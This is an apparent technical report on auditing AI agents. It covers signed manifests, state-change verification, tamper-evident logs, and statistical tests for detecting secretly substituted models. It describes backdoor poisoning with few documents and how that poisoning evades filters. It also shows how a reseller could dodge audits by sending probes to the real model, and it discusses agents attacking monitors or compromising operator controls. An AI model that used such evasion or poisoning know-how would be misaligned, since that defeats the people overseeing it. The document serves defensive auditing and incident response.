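- The tool check looks only at the names of the module and the function. An attacker who rewrote the function and kept its name would pass.
- The simulation runs as one program, and the checks run in the same process as the agent. Someone who controls that process could change the agent and the check together.
- The check happens once, when a request first enters the system. Agents that handle the request later go unchecked.
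- The prototype has no hardware attestation.

Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package in which the organisation receiving a request checks a signed report of what the caller is running. They present this check as one of their main advances, and the shop's bank would want it. But the figures above come from the simulation, not the package. The caller's own computer also writes the report, so a compromised computer can send a false one.

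Together, the checks, including identity, permissions and logging, took only about 174 microseconds per request, and harmless tasks succeeded about as often with them (92%) as without them (91%). They made almost no difference against instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, which is how users manipulated Grok in August 2026. ATI stopped 52% of such attacks with every check on and 51% with none.

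ATI's log records which model acted but not the hash of the prompt. If someone got an altered prompt past the entry check, an investigator could not tell from the log which actions it had affected. Adding the manifest hash to each entry would fix this with almost no overhead.

### Rules for agents that keep changing

Requiring two signatures per change is practical for a prompt that the shop edits once a month, but not for an agent that revises its beliefs about customers all day. He and Yu's Cognitive Continuity Test handles this by having people approve the rules for changes in advance and a program check each proposed change against them.

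Whoever proposes a change submits the hash of the agent's old state, an exact list of edits, the necessary signatures and the supporting evidence. The program applies the listed edits to the old state, and the result must match the proposed new state exactly. If someone has slipped in an edit that isn't on the list, the two will differ. Eight further checks follow, shown here with examples from the refund agent:

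| Check | What it requires | A change that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | The change starts from the expected earlier state | Presenting last month's state as today's next step |
| Authority | Someone entitled to make each edit has signed it | A customer signs an edit reserved for the manager |
| History | Past events remain, or leave an authorised deletion marker | Dropping the record of a refused refund |
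| Time | Nobody has backdated an event or a piece of knowledge | Dating an approval before it arrived |
| Beliefs | The evidence supports this exact belief | Noting a "standing approval" that the cited message contradicts |
| Relationships | Recorded contacts justify a change in trust | Trusting a customer more because of invented orders |
| Norms | Protected rules remain in force | Deleting the $500 rule |
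| Provenance | Required sources exist and match their hashes | Citing a letter that has changed since |

The authority check uses the rules in force before the change. Otherwise, someone could submit an edit that gives them permission to make it. The norms check applies even to people who may normally amend the rules, so a manager with every necessary signature still cannot delete a rule the shop has marked as permanent.

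After an "indeterminate" verdict, the agent should keep its old state until the missing evidence arrives. Even after a "valid" verdict, a real system should activate the new state only after confirming that the agent's state hasn't changed in the meantime, because two changes can each be valid on their own and still conflict. He and Yu specify this step but have not built it.

They also tried a simpler verifier that checked only lineage, meaning the signatures, receipts and links to earlier states. It accepted 80% of the invalid changes in their synthetic test set. The exact figure reflects how they built the set, since eight of the ten kinds of invalid change had valid lineage. The result still illustrates the danger of mistaking an authentic signature on a forbidden change for permission.

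The full check took a median of about 6 milliseconds for one edit, and 173 milliseconds for 256 edits with a large amount of evidence, not counting the time to fetch the evidence.

The test does not cover the model's weights. Its example of moving an agent to a different model changes only the model's recorded name and runs no model. Two models with the same memories and rules can behave quite differently, so the shop needs a signed manifest for the model and prompt as well as rules like these for memory.

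Rules can also be weakened gradually. A manager might raise the refund limit from $500 to $600, then to $750, with a proper signature each time. The researchers He and Yu prove that protected rules survive any number of valid changes, but only if every version of the policy protects them, and they acknowledge that the policy could still weaken gradually. A verifier should therefore compare the current rules with the original ones as well as with the previous version.

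### Changes made before anyone signed

A model's hash, like a log record's, can reveal only changes made after the hash was computed. If an attacker corrupted the model during training, the publisher signs the corrupted weights, the shop verifies them, and every later check passes.

Banerjee and Aarne describe two such corruptions that are hard to find. A *backdoor* is harmful behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model with a *secret loyalty* would work for someone else's interests without a trigger. They thought the models of the time lacked the abilities a secret loyalty would require, but that future models might have them.

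An attacker may need only a small number of malicious documents to plant a backdoor in a model. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers, 250 were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. An outsider can put such documents on public websites and wait for an AI company to collect them for training.

Filtering the training data helps less than one might expect, as Banerjee and Aarne show with a rough calculation. The 250 documents come to about 287,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Suppose a company trains a model on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. One token in a thousand gets through, so the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much:

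```
287,000 × 1,000 = 287 million tokens
287 million / 100 trillion = 0.00029% of the training data
```

The calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment, which nobody has shown. Filters can also do much worse than 99.9%. In one attack that Banerjee and Aarne cite, a language model that was told exactly how the poisoning worked still failed to pick out the poisoned examples.

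A company can start keeping tamper-evident records before it has a finished model to sign. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording where and when each piece of data was collected, which model generated any artificial data, and every filter or edit applied. Changes to the data or the filters should need approval from more than one person.

The training run is harder to record. The weights change at every step, so there is no approved hash to compare them with. Saving the full state at each step would let an auditor retrace the run, but Banerjee and Aarne expect the storage demands to be a serious bottleneck. Auditors could instead repeat parts of the run and compare the results, but training the same model twice on the same data does not usually give identical weights. Researchers are working on training methods that would make the weights reproducible.

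These records will rarely reveal a backdoor by themselves, since a poisoned document can have an ordinary source and date. But once someone has discovered the backdoor, perhaps through behavioural tests, the company can use the records to look up where the poisoned data came from, who approved it, and which other models it trained on the same data.

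## Testing from outside whether the system has been changed

Manifests, signatures and hardware reports depend on the operator's cooperation. A customer who rents a model over the internet often gets none of them and sees only the replies. Suppose the shop rents its refund agent's model from a reseller. The reseller could save money by secretly serving a cheaper model than the one it promised and bills for. The shop can't detect the swap by reading a few replies, because even an unchanged model words its answers differently each time, and a cheaper model often answers well.

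The shop can treat the question as a statistical test, which has four parts:

- The *reference* is a set of replies that the shop trusts to come from the promised model. It might get them from the developer's own service or from a downloaded copy of the weights.
- The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the reseller's replies follow the same probabilities as the reference.
- The *false-alarm rate* is how often the test flags a reseller when the null hypothesis is true. The shop chooses it in advance, and 5% is a common choice.
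- The *power* is how often the test flags a reseller when something really has changed. It rises with the size of the change and the number of replies.

A test that never flags anyone has no false alarms and no power, so neither figure means much without the other.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the problem in this form. In their main experiments, they gave 25 prompts to the reference model and to the model under test, and collected about 10 replies per prompt from each. They then compared the replies in pairs, counting the positions at which two replies had the same token. If both sets come from one model, a reference reply should match a reseller's reply about as well as it matches another reference reply. The test statistic is

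```
distance = match within the reference
         + match within the reseller's replies
         - 2 × match between the two sets
```

Suppose two reference replies match at 12 positions on average, and so do two of the reseller's replies, but a reference reply and a reseller's reply match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, whereas it would be close to 0 if both sets of replies came from the same model. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the shop can pool the replies to each prompt, split them at random into two groups and recompute the distance. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is about 0.008, which is below the 0.05 threshold, so the shop flags the reseller.

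The test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked. It was much less likely to detect that weights had been rounded from 32 to 16 bits. It also detected further training on computer code, even though the prompts asked only for continuations of Wikipedia articles. An auditor may therefore notice a change to the weights without having to guess which subject it affects.

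In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) that offered Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. They flagged 11 endpoints as different from the weights Meta had released. One company's version of a small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this.)

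*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. The rate was usually close to 5%, which is how often a test at the 5% level flags an unchanged model by chance. Gao and colleagues had earlier detected similar compression fairly well, so the test's power seems to depend heavily on the model and the prompts.

### Honest providers with different settings

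An honest provider can also fail such a test if it uses a different *temperature* (the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are), penalises repeated words or adds its own system prompt. Gao and colleagues made a small allowance for this by flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the model. Their null hypothesis was *composite*, meaning that it covered more than one acceptable version.

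Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, extend the allowance to between 16 and 19 configurations. Their method needs the promised model's weights, because the auditor runs the model locally to measure how surprising each reply is. A token that the model thought had a 1-in-2 chance carries 1 bit of surprise, and a token with a 1-in-1,024 chance carries 10 bits. The score for a whole reply is

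```
z = (actual surprise - expected surprise) / standard deviation
```

The auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores of all the replies average about zero. This removes most of the effect of an honest provider's settings, which tend to shift every reply together. A substitute model produces individual replies that remain surprising at any temperature. The auditor counts the replies that score above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count is higher than almost any acceptable configuration would produce.

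With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a provider replaced 10% of its replies, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Mei and colleagues simulated these dishonest providers by mixing real replies from the substitutes with replies from the promised model. One substitute was an older release of the same model on its developer's own platform. In tests with long replies, the method detected it only 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the replies.

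Audit results depend heavily on the list of acceptable configurations. When Mei and colleagues removed the five configurations that penalise repetition, they wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short replies. Their 26 endpoints exclude one that openly adds its own system prompt. That endpoint failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

Tolerating different settings also reduces a test's statistical power. When they adjusted Model Equality Testing to accept the same range of settings, it caught none of the 10% substitutions in their main comparison.

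### When only a few requests go to a substitute

Suppose the reseller sends a random 1% of requests to a cheaper model. The chance that 200 probes include at least one of its replies is

```
1 - 0.99^200 = 0.87
```

The shop would need 459 probes to raise this chance to 99%. But it might not recognise a substitute's reply, because the promised model also writes an odd reply now and then. In one of Mei and colleagues' settings, an endpoint failed only if more than 5 of its 200 replies were highly surprising. If the substitute wrote 1% of replies, the shop would receive about two from it in 200, so the endpoint would usually pass even if both were highly surprising.

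| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Expected substitute replies in 200 | Chance of at least one | Power in that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 87% | Not tested |
| 5% | 10 | Over 99.9% | 19% |
| 10% | 20 | Over 99.9% | 69% |
| 25% | 50 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

The substitute here was the previous release of the promised model, from a different provider than the nearly undetectable one. A model from another family was much easier to detect, with 94% power at a 5% share.

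The table also assumes that the reseller chooses at random which requests to send to the substitute. If it sends only requests for refunds above $500, a shop that tests with general questions will never receive a reply from the substitute.

### Asking a model to pick a colour

An auditor without the weights can compare the reseller's responses with those of the developer's official service. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, a method they call *distributional fingerprint auditing*. Models are poor at choosing randomly, and the options they pick most often differ from model to model.

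The auditor asks the official service five such questions 1,000 times each and stores the counts. Each later audit asks the reseller the same questions 50 times each, or 250 requests in total. Suppose one question asks for a colour (the counts are invented):

| | Blue | Green | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official service | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reseller | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

If both served the same model, the reseller's expected counts would be about 34 blue, 10 green and 5 red. Differences at least this large would then have a probability of about 1 in 20,000, according to Pearson's chi-squared test, the standard test for such tables.

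The auditor then has to combine the five questions. Averaging the p-values would bury one striking result under four dull ones, so Miao and colleagues use the Cauchy combination:

```
T = average of tan(π × (0.5 - p)) over the five questions
combined p = 0.5 - arctan(T) / π
```

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to T, while a very small one adds a lot. If the other four questions each give 0.5 and the colour question gives 0.0001 (the smallest value the method uses), the combined p-value is 0.0005, whereas the average of the five is about 0.4.

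Miao and colleagues tested their method on all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. Even for the hardest pair, the average combined p-value was about 0.005. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. The method can also estimate which known model is answering and how often, but they tested this only in simulations based on stored replies.

The method is very sensitive to an honest provider's settings. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the prompt or settings in 26 ways, though not every change was possible on every model. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits, but some minor changes made the other three models fail often. A request for direct answers or a particular format made DeepSeek Flash fail at least 99% of the time. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after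 any of the larger changes. A shop that uses this method therefore needs to know the reseller's settings, or at least to get the same settings from the official service.

### Comparing tool choices

The refund agent does most of its work by calling tools, and some services return only the tool call. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares these calls instead of text. It offers a model several tools that could do the same job, such as three email services, and records which one the model picks. It shuffles the tools randomly so that a preference for the first one listed doesn't distort the result. An audit uses 20 such situations 50 times each, or 1,000 requests, and typically costs less than $1. For comparison, the auditor needs tool choices from a trusted copy of the model or from its developer's service.

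AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 different models and raised no false alarm when it compared each model with itself. Wang and colleagues then added system prompts of three lengths to five small, unchanged models, which gave each method 15 chances to raise a false alarm. AgentProv raised one, a rank-based text test raised eight, and Model Equality Testing raised ten, including three when the added prompt was a single space. The difference is large, although five models is a small sample.

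AgentProv is weak against partial substitution. In one test it passed a provider that sent half its requests to a cheaper model, and in another it passed one that sent 60%. Wang and colleagues argue that having to serve the real model so often limits what a provider can gain. But a reseller that uses a cheaper model for half its requests could still save a lot of money.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Requests per audit | An honest provider that adds a system prompt |
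|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Replies from a trusted copy or service | About 250 | Flagged in 10 of 15 tests |
| API-TAIL | The promised model's weights | 200 | One such endpoint failed 79% to 99% of audits |
| Distributional fingerprints | 5,000 stored replies from a trusted service | 250 | Varies widely by model and prompt |
| AgentProv | Tool choices from a trusted copy or service | 1,000 | Flagged in 1 of 15 tests |

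Despite the last column, AgentProv isn't the best choice for every auditor. Its tolerance of system prompts helps when checking the model, but the prompt is also part of the agent's operational identity. If someone deletes the words "and state the amount" from the refund agent's instructions, AgentProv probably won't detect the change. An auditor who suspects this change can check for it without statistics by submitting a test refund above $500 and reading the question the manager receives.

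Some services also return summaries of a model's reasoning, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using these summaries as evidence of whether the model has been substituted.

### Testing every day

A single audit can't show what the reseller will serve next month, so the shop may want to test daily. At the 5% significance level, daily testing would produce about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) even if the model never changed. Suppose the reseller serves a different model on four days of the year, and the test has a power of 77%. The shop would then get about three true alarms and 18 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be real.

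Repeating the test with new replies after each alarm reduces false alarms. If the errors are independent, both tests give a false alarm on about one day a year (365 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9). The power falls to about 59%, because both tests must detect the change. Repetition doesn't help when a false alarm has a lasting cause, such as a new but harmless system prompt.

Hourly testing makes the problem worse, producing 438 false alarms a year per endpoint at the 5% level. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, therefore used a far stricter rule when they monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and asked for a single token, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. They compared each day's probabilities with the previous day's and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12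 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year of monitoring.

Watching one endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities the method uses.

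*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's output. It looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that even at the lowest temperature the model sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time. The researchers applied the method to 131 endpoints, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier output-only methods.

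Both methods compare the endpoint's new replies with its past ones, so the shop doesn't need access to the official model. But a reseller that has served the wrong model since the first day will pass every time.

### Conversation history

Auditors usually collect reference replies in new conversations, while a customer's agent may be many messages into an old one. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that this difference can make a test miss a replaced model or flag an unchanged one. A model that continues a conversation tends to take on the style of the earlier replies, so a replacement can come to resemble the model that wrote them. An unchanged model's answers also drift as a conversation grows. When the references came from new conversations, Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged each of the nine models tested in at least 55% of trials.

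His remedy is to give the official model the same conversation history and compare its replies with the reseller's. For each message, the auditor collects four official replies and ranks all five by how closely they resemble the official model's usual writing. If the reseller is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places, so coming last once proves nothing. The chance of an honest reseller coming last four times in a row is 1 in 625.

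On two commercial models, the test flagged 5.6% of honest conversations and 81% of conversations with a substitute after four messages. This took 16 calls to the official model, which cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet. The auditor needs to make those calls at about the same time as the reseller replies. In an earlier trial with references two to four days newer, Tian wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest conversations.

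### What an alarm establishes

A positive result is evidence that the endpoint's replies differ from the reference by more than chance would explain. Miao and colleagues say their test can't distinguish a substitute model from an added tool, a document search or some other change in how the provider runs the model. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that a positive result doesn't prove substitution or misconduct.

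Changes in a system's outputs often have innocent causes. Chauvin and colleagues describe how faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A good outside test might have found the problem sooner, but it would not have shown whether the degradation was accidental or deliberate.

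The shop can narrow down the cause by combining tests. If a text test flags the endpoint but a tool-choice test doesn't, a changed prompt or setting is more likely than a different model. The shop can also compare its own token count for each request with the count the provider reports for billing. A higher reported count suggests that the provider added hidden text, though a dishonest provider could misreport the count. Wang and colleagues found that the counts for 44% of 75 endpoints didn't match the model's official format. They compared the tests on nine endpoints, five of which had extra tokens. Model Equality Testing flagged all five, while AgentProv flagged only the one with the most extra text. This pattern is suggestive at best, because nobody outside the providers knows what those endpoints were running.

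The shop needs other evidence to establish intent, so it should ask the reseller for the manifest in force on that date and any record of an approved change. It may not get an answer. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to share details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly.

A pass is weak evidence that the system has not been changed. A reseller that recognises the probes can send them to the real model and everything else to the substitute. Questions about random colours are easy to recognise, so the shop should also use ordinary customer requests and change them often. A probe is also unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. The training that planted the backdoor might still shift other replies enough for a test to detect, but only if the reference dates from before that training.

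### When the operator replaces the model openly

Sometimes the shop deliberately changes the model but keeps the same instructions, memory and rules. It wants to know whether the agent will still behave as it did before.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with three openly available models in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave each model the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure. The agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then made a choice in a case from one of 12 regulated fields and responded to a challenge to that choice. To measure ordinary variation, they ran each model twice in the same configuration, and the results differed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

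| Model | Strong promise to follow the rules | Followed the rules after the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 94.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 100% | 93.8% |

Switching between Gemma and GLM changed compliance by 3.3 points, and switching between Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5 points (Kang and colleagues calculated these figures from unrounded data). They count both differences as significant, but the smaller one is only just significant and probably would not be after correcting for three comparisons. Switching between GLM and DeepSeek made no clear difference.

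An operator who had only asked the agents about their commitment would have found no change. The shared description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models. Adding a note telling the agent that its identity and values had not changed made no clear difference.

The results of such tests depend on how the questions are worded. *Identity Is More Than Recall* gave agents 16 invented identities, each with a name, a mission and a "parent" identity from which it descended. The agents named the parent in all 48 trials when asked directly, but in only one when asked to describe themselves and where they came from. A tester who used the direct question before a replacement and the open one afterwards could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a loss of identity in the new model. Scores also depend on which model judges the answers,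 and two judges' average scores for the same answers differed by 12.5 points. The benchmark has not yet tested an agent before and after an actual change of model.

For the refund agent, the shop should write cases from its own business, including customers who insist on a large refund without approval. It should run each case twice on the old model and once on the new one, with the same wording each time, and score the runs by what reaches a test copy of the payment service. Fifty cases are too few to detect a difference as small as the 3.3 percentage points between Gemma and GLM, which would amount to fewer than two cases. Kang and colleagues used 480 runs for each model and configuration.

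## Verifying a log and acting on a failed check

Outside tests can show that an agent behaves differently from before, but not what it did in the meantime. To find that out, someone has to check the log. Suppose the shop hands its auditor a log of 1,000 records, including the disputed $4,000 refund. The auditor should work in this order:

1. Get the latest root or chain hash, and the number of records it covers, from someone outside the shop.
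2. Check the signatures, using public keys that did not come with the log.
3. Recompute the chain or tree from the records and compare the result with the outside value.
4. Look for gaps in the sequence numbers, heartbeats, references between records and manifest hashes.
5. Match the entries against the records of counterparties, such as the bank.
6. Read the entries.

Step 1 requires an outsider because anyone who rewrote the log can also supply a matching root. The auditor should not use the shop's checking software either, because a doctored copy could report a pass whatever the log contains.

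In step 2, a valid signature proves little if an attacker may have the signing key. DigiCert (2020), a certificate authority, announced that it was shutting down one of its certificate logs because attackers might have obtained the log's signing key. It did not believe anyone had misused the key, but it advised certificate authorities to replace any receipt they got from the log after 5 p.m. on 2 May. The time of receipt matters because a thief can backdate a forged signature, and the same applies to the shop's signed roots.

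The auditor should read the entries last because a detailed entry is persuasive even when it is false. Before reading the manager's approval, the auditor should know whether it is the entry the shop committed to.

### Verified, tampered or incomplete

| Outcome | What the auditor found | What the auditor can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records reproduce the outside root, with no visible gaps or conflicts | Nobody has changed these records since the commitment | Whether they were true when written, and whether the recorder missed anything |
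| Tampered | The records do not reproduce the root, and no innocent cause explains why | Someone changed the log after the shop committed to it | Who did it, and often what the original contained |
| Incomplete | A gap, a missing key or root, or an event that only a counterparty recorded | The log cannot settle questions that depend on the missing part | Whether someone hid the evidence or lost it |

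Different parts of one log can have different outcomes. Suppose the auditor has kept the shop's chain hash after every hundred records, and the 1,000 records no longer lead to the last one. The auditor can restart the calculation from each hash on file:

| Records | Starting point | Does the result match the next hash on file? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 600 | The agreed starting value, then each hash on file | Yes, six times |
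| 601 to 700 | The hash after record 600 | No |
| 701 to 1,000 | The hash after record 700, then each later one | Yes, three times |

The change is therefore somewhere in records 601 to 700, and the other 900 records are as trustworthy as before. If the auditor had kept only the last hash, one altered record would have cast doubt on all 1,000. The auditor cannot yet check any records written since the last commitment.

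### Innocent causes

A failed check does not yet mean that anyone lied.

| Cause | What the auditor sees | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The record format changed | Every record after a certain date fails | Apply the rules for the format version named in each record |
| Two programs encode the same values differently | The hashes differ but the values look the same | Hash the original bytes |
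| A clock was wrong | The times are out of order, but the hashes match | Compare the times with a counterparty's |
| Someone lost a key | The auditor cannot check tags or open payloads | Compare the chain with outside hashes, which needs no key |
| Hardware failed | One record or hash is wrong and its neighbours are fine | Compare copies, and try flipping single bits |

Timestamp errors can come from the database rather than the clock. Gable (2022) reports in *Oak 2022* that a few entries in a certificate log had timestamps days or weeks later than those of neighbouring entries. His team traced the errors to a database migration three months earlier.

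### The bit that ended Yeti 2022

The best-documented accidental failure made Yeti 2022, a certificate log that DigiCert ran, permanently unusable. Ayer (2021) reports in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* that his monitoring service raised an alert at 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021. The root it had computed from the log's first 65,569,149 entries differed from the root that the log had signed for that size. Google's monitors had also detected problems, so the fault was not in Ayer's system.

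Later that day, Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. The hash of the certificate in that position was not in the tree. DigiCert then reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before the log signed its root. To test this, Ayer computed the correct hash and flipped each of its bits in turn. One of the altered hashes was in the tree and produced the signed root.

Andrew Ayer's message to the mailing list for certificate logs gives both hashes. Converted to hexadecimal, they begin:

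```
correct hash:      b7 2e bd ...
hash in the tree:  b6 2e bd ...
```

In binary, b7 is 10110111 and b6 is 10110110. The rest of the two hashes is identical.

DigiCert could not repair the log. Making the entry match the wrong hash would have required finding data with exactly that hash, which nobody can do. Signing a corrected root would have given the log two signed roots for the same size, which would have looked like equivocation. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, announced that Chrome would stop counting new receipts from the log on 21 July. He emphasised that there was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault, and that hardware faults or even cosmic rays can flip a bit. Existing certificates kept working because Chrome already required receipts from more than one log.

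The single bit is also strong evidence that nobody had swapped the certificate. Two different certificates have unrelated hashes, which typically differ in about 128 of their 256 bits. The chance that they differ in exactly one is

```
256 / 2^256 = 2^-248
```

Someone with access to the server could have flipped the bit deliberately to wreck the log, but not to hide a certificate.

The shop can catch this kind of fault while it is still repairable. Just before signing a root, the recorder should read the stored records back, hash them again and compare the results with the tree. If a wrong hash still gets through, the auditor can check every other record, because their inclusion proofs use the hash that is in the tree.

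A second copy on separate hardware helps with cruder failures. Database failures ended two more of DigiCert's logs (DeBlasio, 2022, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*), and unrecoverable errors ended another in 2025 (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*).

### Telling a fault from falsification

Ayer's test suggests a general rule of accepting an innocent explanation only if it reproduces the hash that an outsider holds. Suppose the shop's log shows a $40 refund that doesn't match the auditor's hash, and the shop blames a change of format. The auditor can put the record back into the old format and hash it again. If the result matches, the shop was right. If it matches only when the refund is changed to $4,000, someone altered the amount.

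When a key is lost or a disk fails, the auditor has nothing to reproduce and has to look at the circumstances. A disk failure that destroyed a month of records from six systems is easier to believe than one that destroyed only the hour of the disputed refund. The explanation is also more credible if staff reported the loss before anyone asked for the records. If doubt remains, the auditor records the outcome as "incomplete" rather than "tampered".

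### The Copilot gap

A log can pass every cryptographic check and still lack important events. Microsoft 365 keeps an audit log of who opened which files, including files opened through its AI assistant, Copilot. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes used a file without the log recording it. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he found the gap by accident while testing a product that relied on the log. Customers could therefore have found it the same way.

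By Korman's account, Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told him a full fix would be out on 17 August. It did not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. Its stated reason was that it would install the fix automatically, so customers had nothing to do. In a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the flaw. Korman later learned that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had reported it a year earlier.

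Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) confirmed that the records named the files again after the fix. It also found that Microsoft seemed to have changed the format of a separate set of compliance records and now encoded part of each interaction. A customer who hashed converted copies might have mistaken that harmless change for tampering. However, hash checks would not have detected the missing file names.

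heise online's *AI assistant* calls the logs falsified in its headline. They were certainly wrong, but neither Korman's account nor the later check suggests that anyone at Microsoft intended this. The fix also did nothing for records written before it. An auditor should treat the earlier Copilot records as incomplete, and should not take a missing file name as evidence that nobody opened the file.

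*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes a related gap in the logging of changes to agents themselves. Knowles changed an agent's settings in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and then looked for the changes in the audit log. After 24 hours, four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged were still missing, including changes to who could use the agent without signing in and to whether its conversations were logged. Someone could therefore have secretly altered what this report calls the agent's operational identity.

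Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but in November Knowles found that two had stopped appearing reliably. In March 2026 Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem. Testing a log only at purchase is therefore not enough. Every week, the shop could make a small refund to its own card, change a setting on a test agent, and check that both events reach the log.

### Responding to a failed check

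The shop should first preserve the evidence, because restarting a machine or cleaning up a database can destroy it. It should copy the log, the agent's memory, its prompts and manifests, and the gateway's records. It should hash the copies, send the hashes to its auditor the same hour, and investigate using only the copies. Nobody should try to repair the chain by recomputing its hashes, because even a well-intentioned engineer would leave the log in the same state as a falsifier would.

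Meanwhile, the shop should revoke the agent's payment credential and keep the log's administrator out of the investigation, since the administrator is also a suspect.

The shop should respond the same way if the recorder stops recording, because it cannot tell at first whether the cause is an attack or a full disk. Once the recorder is running again, the accountant can use the bank's ledger to reconstruct the refunds missing from the log. Whoever adds them should sign them as new entries and mark them as reconstructions, so that nobody later mistakes them for original records.

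The shop then needs a *verified baseline*, a version of the system it can show is unaltered. Last night's backup may contain the intruder's changes. Suppose the first sign of trouble dates from Tuesday at 10:00, and the auditor holds a manifest and a memory root from Monday at midnight. The shop should restore the versions that match those hashes. If it later finds an earlier sign of trouble, it has to go further back. Someone also has to review the memories the agent has stored since Monday before the agent gets any of them back.

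### What the US agencies recommend

In October 2026, three US agencies published similar advice for companies that train and test highly capable agents. They were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, which may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.)

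The practices concern *control incidents*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed. So the $4,000 refund would not be a control incident if the customer's letter caused it. The shop would need the same records to find out whether it did.

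National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarise the advice on logs, monitors and restarts:

- On logging, operators should keep agents away from the logs and retain tamper-resistant, time-stamped records. These should be detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning. After an incident, operators should also preserve the model's weights, its environment and any actions that the controls rejected, as far as the investigation needs them.
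- On monitor tampering, operators should have people and AI systems attack the monitors as a test. They should also assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. Their shutdown policies should cover monitors that fail or that someone has tampered with.
- On restarting, operators should rebuild from verified baselines, including the weights, the harness and the tool settings. They should confirm that monitoring, logging and shutdown work, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. They should also document the decision to restart and the risk they accept.

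The agencies also recommend that people verify the key facts, and that any AI model used for cross-checking come from a different family than the model under investigation. A model from the same family might have the same blind spots.

A "tamper-resistant" log is not necessarily tamper-evident, so a company that follows the practices should also give its roots to outsiders.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company also objects that the agencies list the model, harness, host machine and network as layers to monitor, but leave out the credentials and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. Records from that layer are valuable because the agent does not write them.

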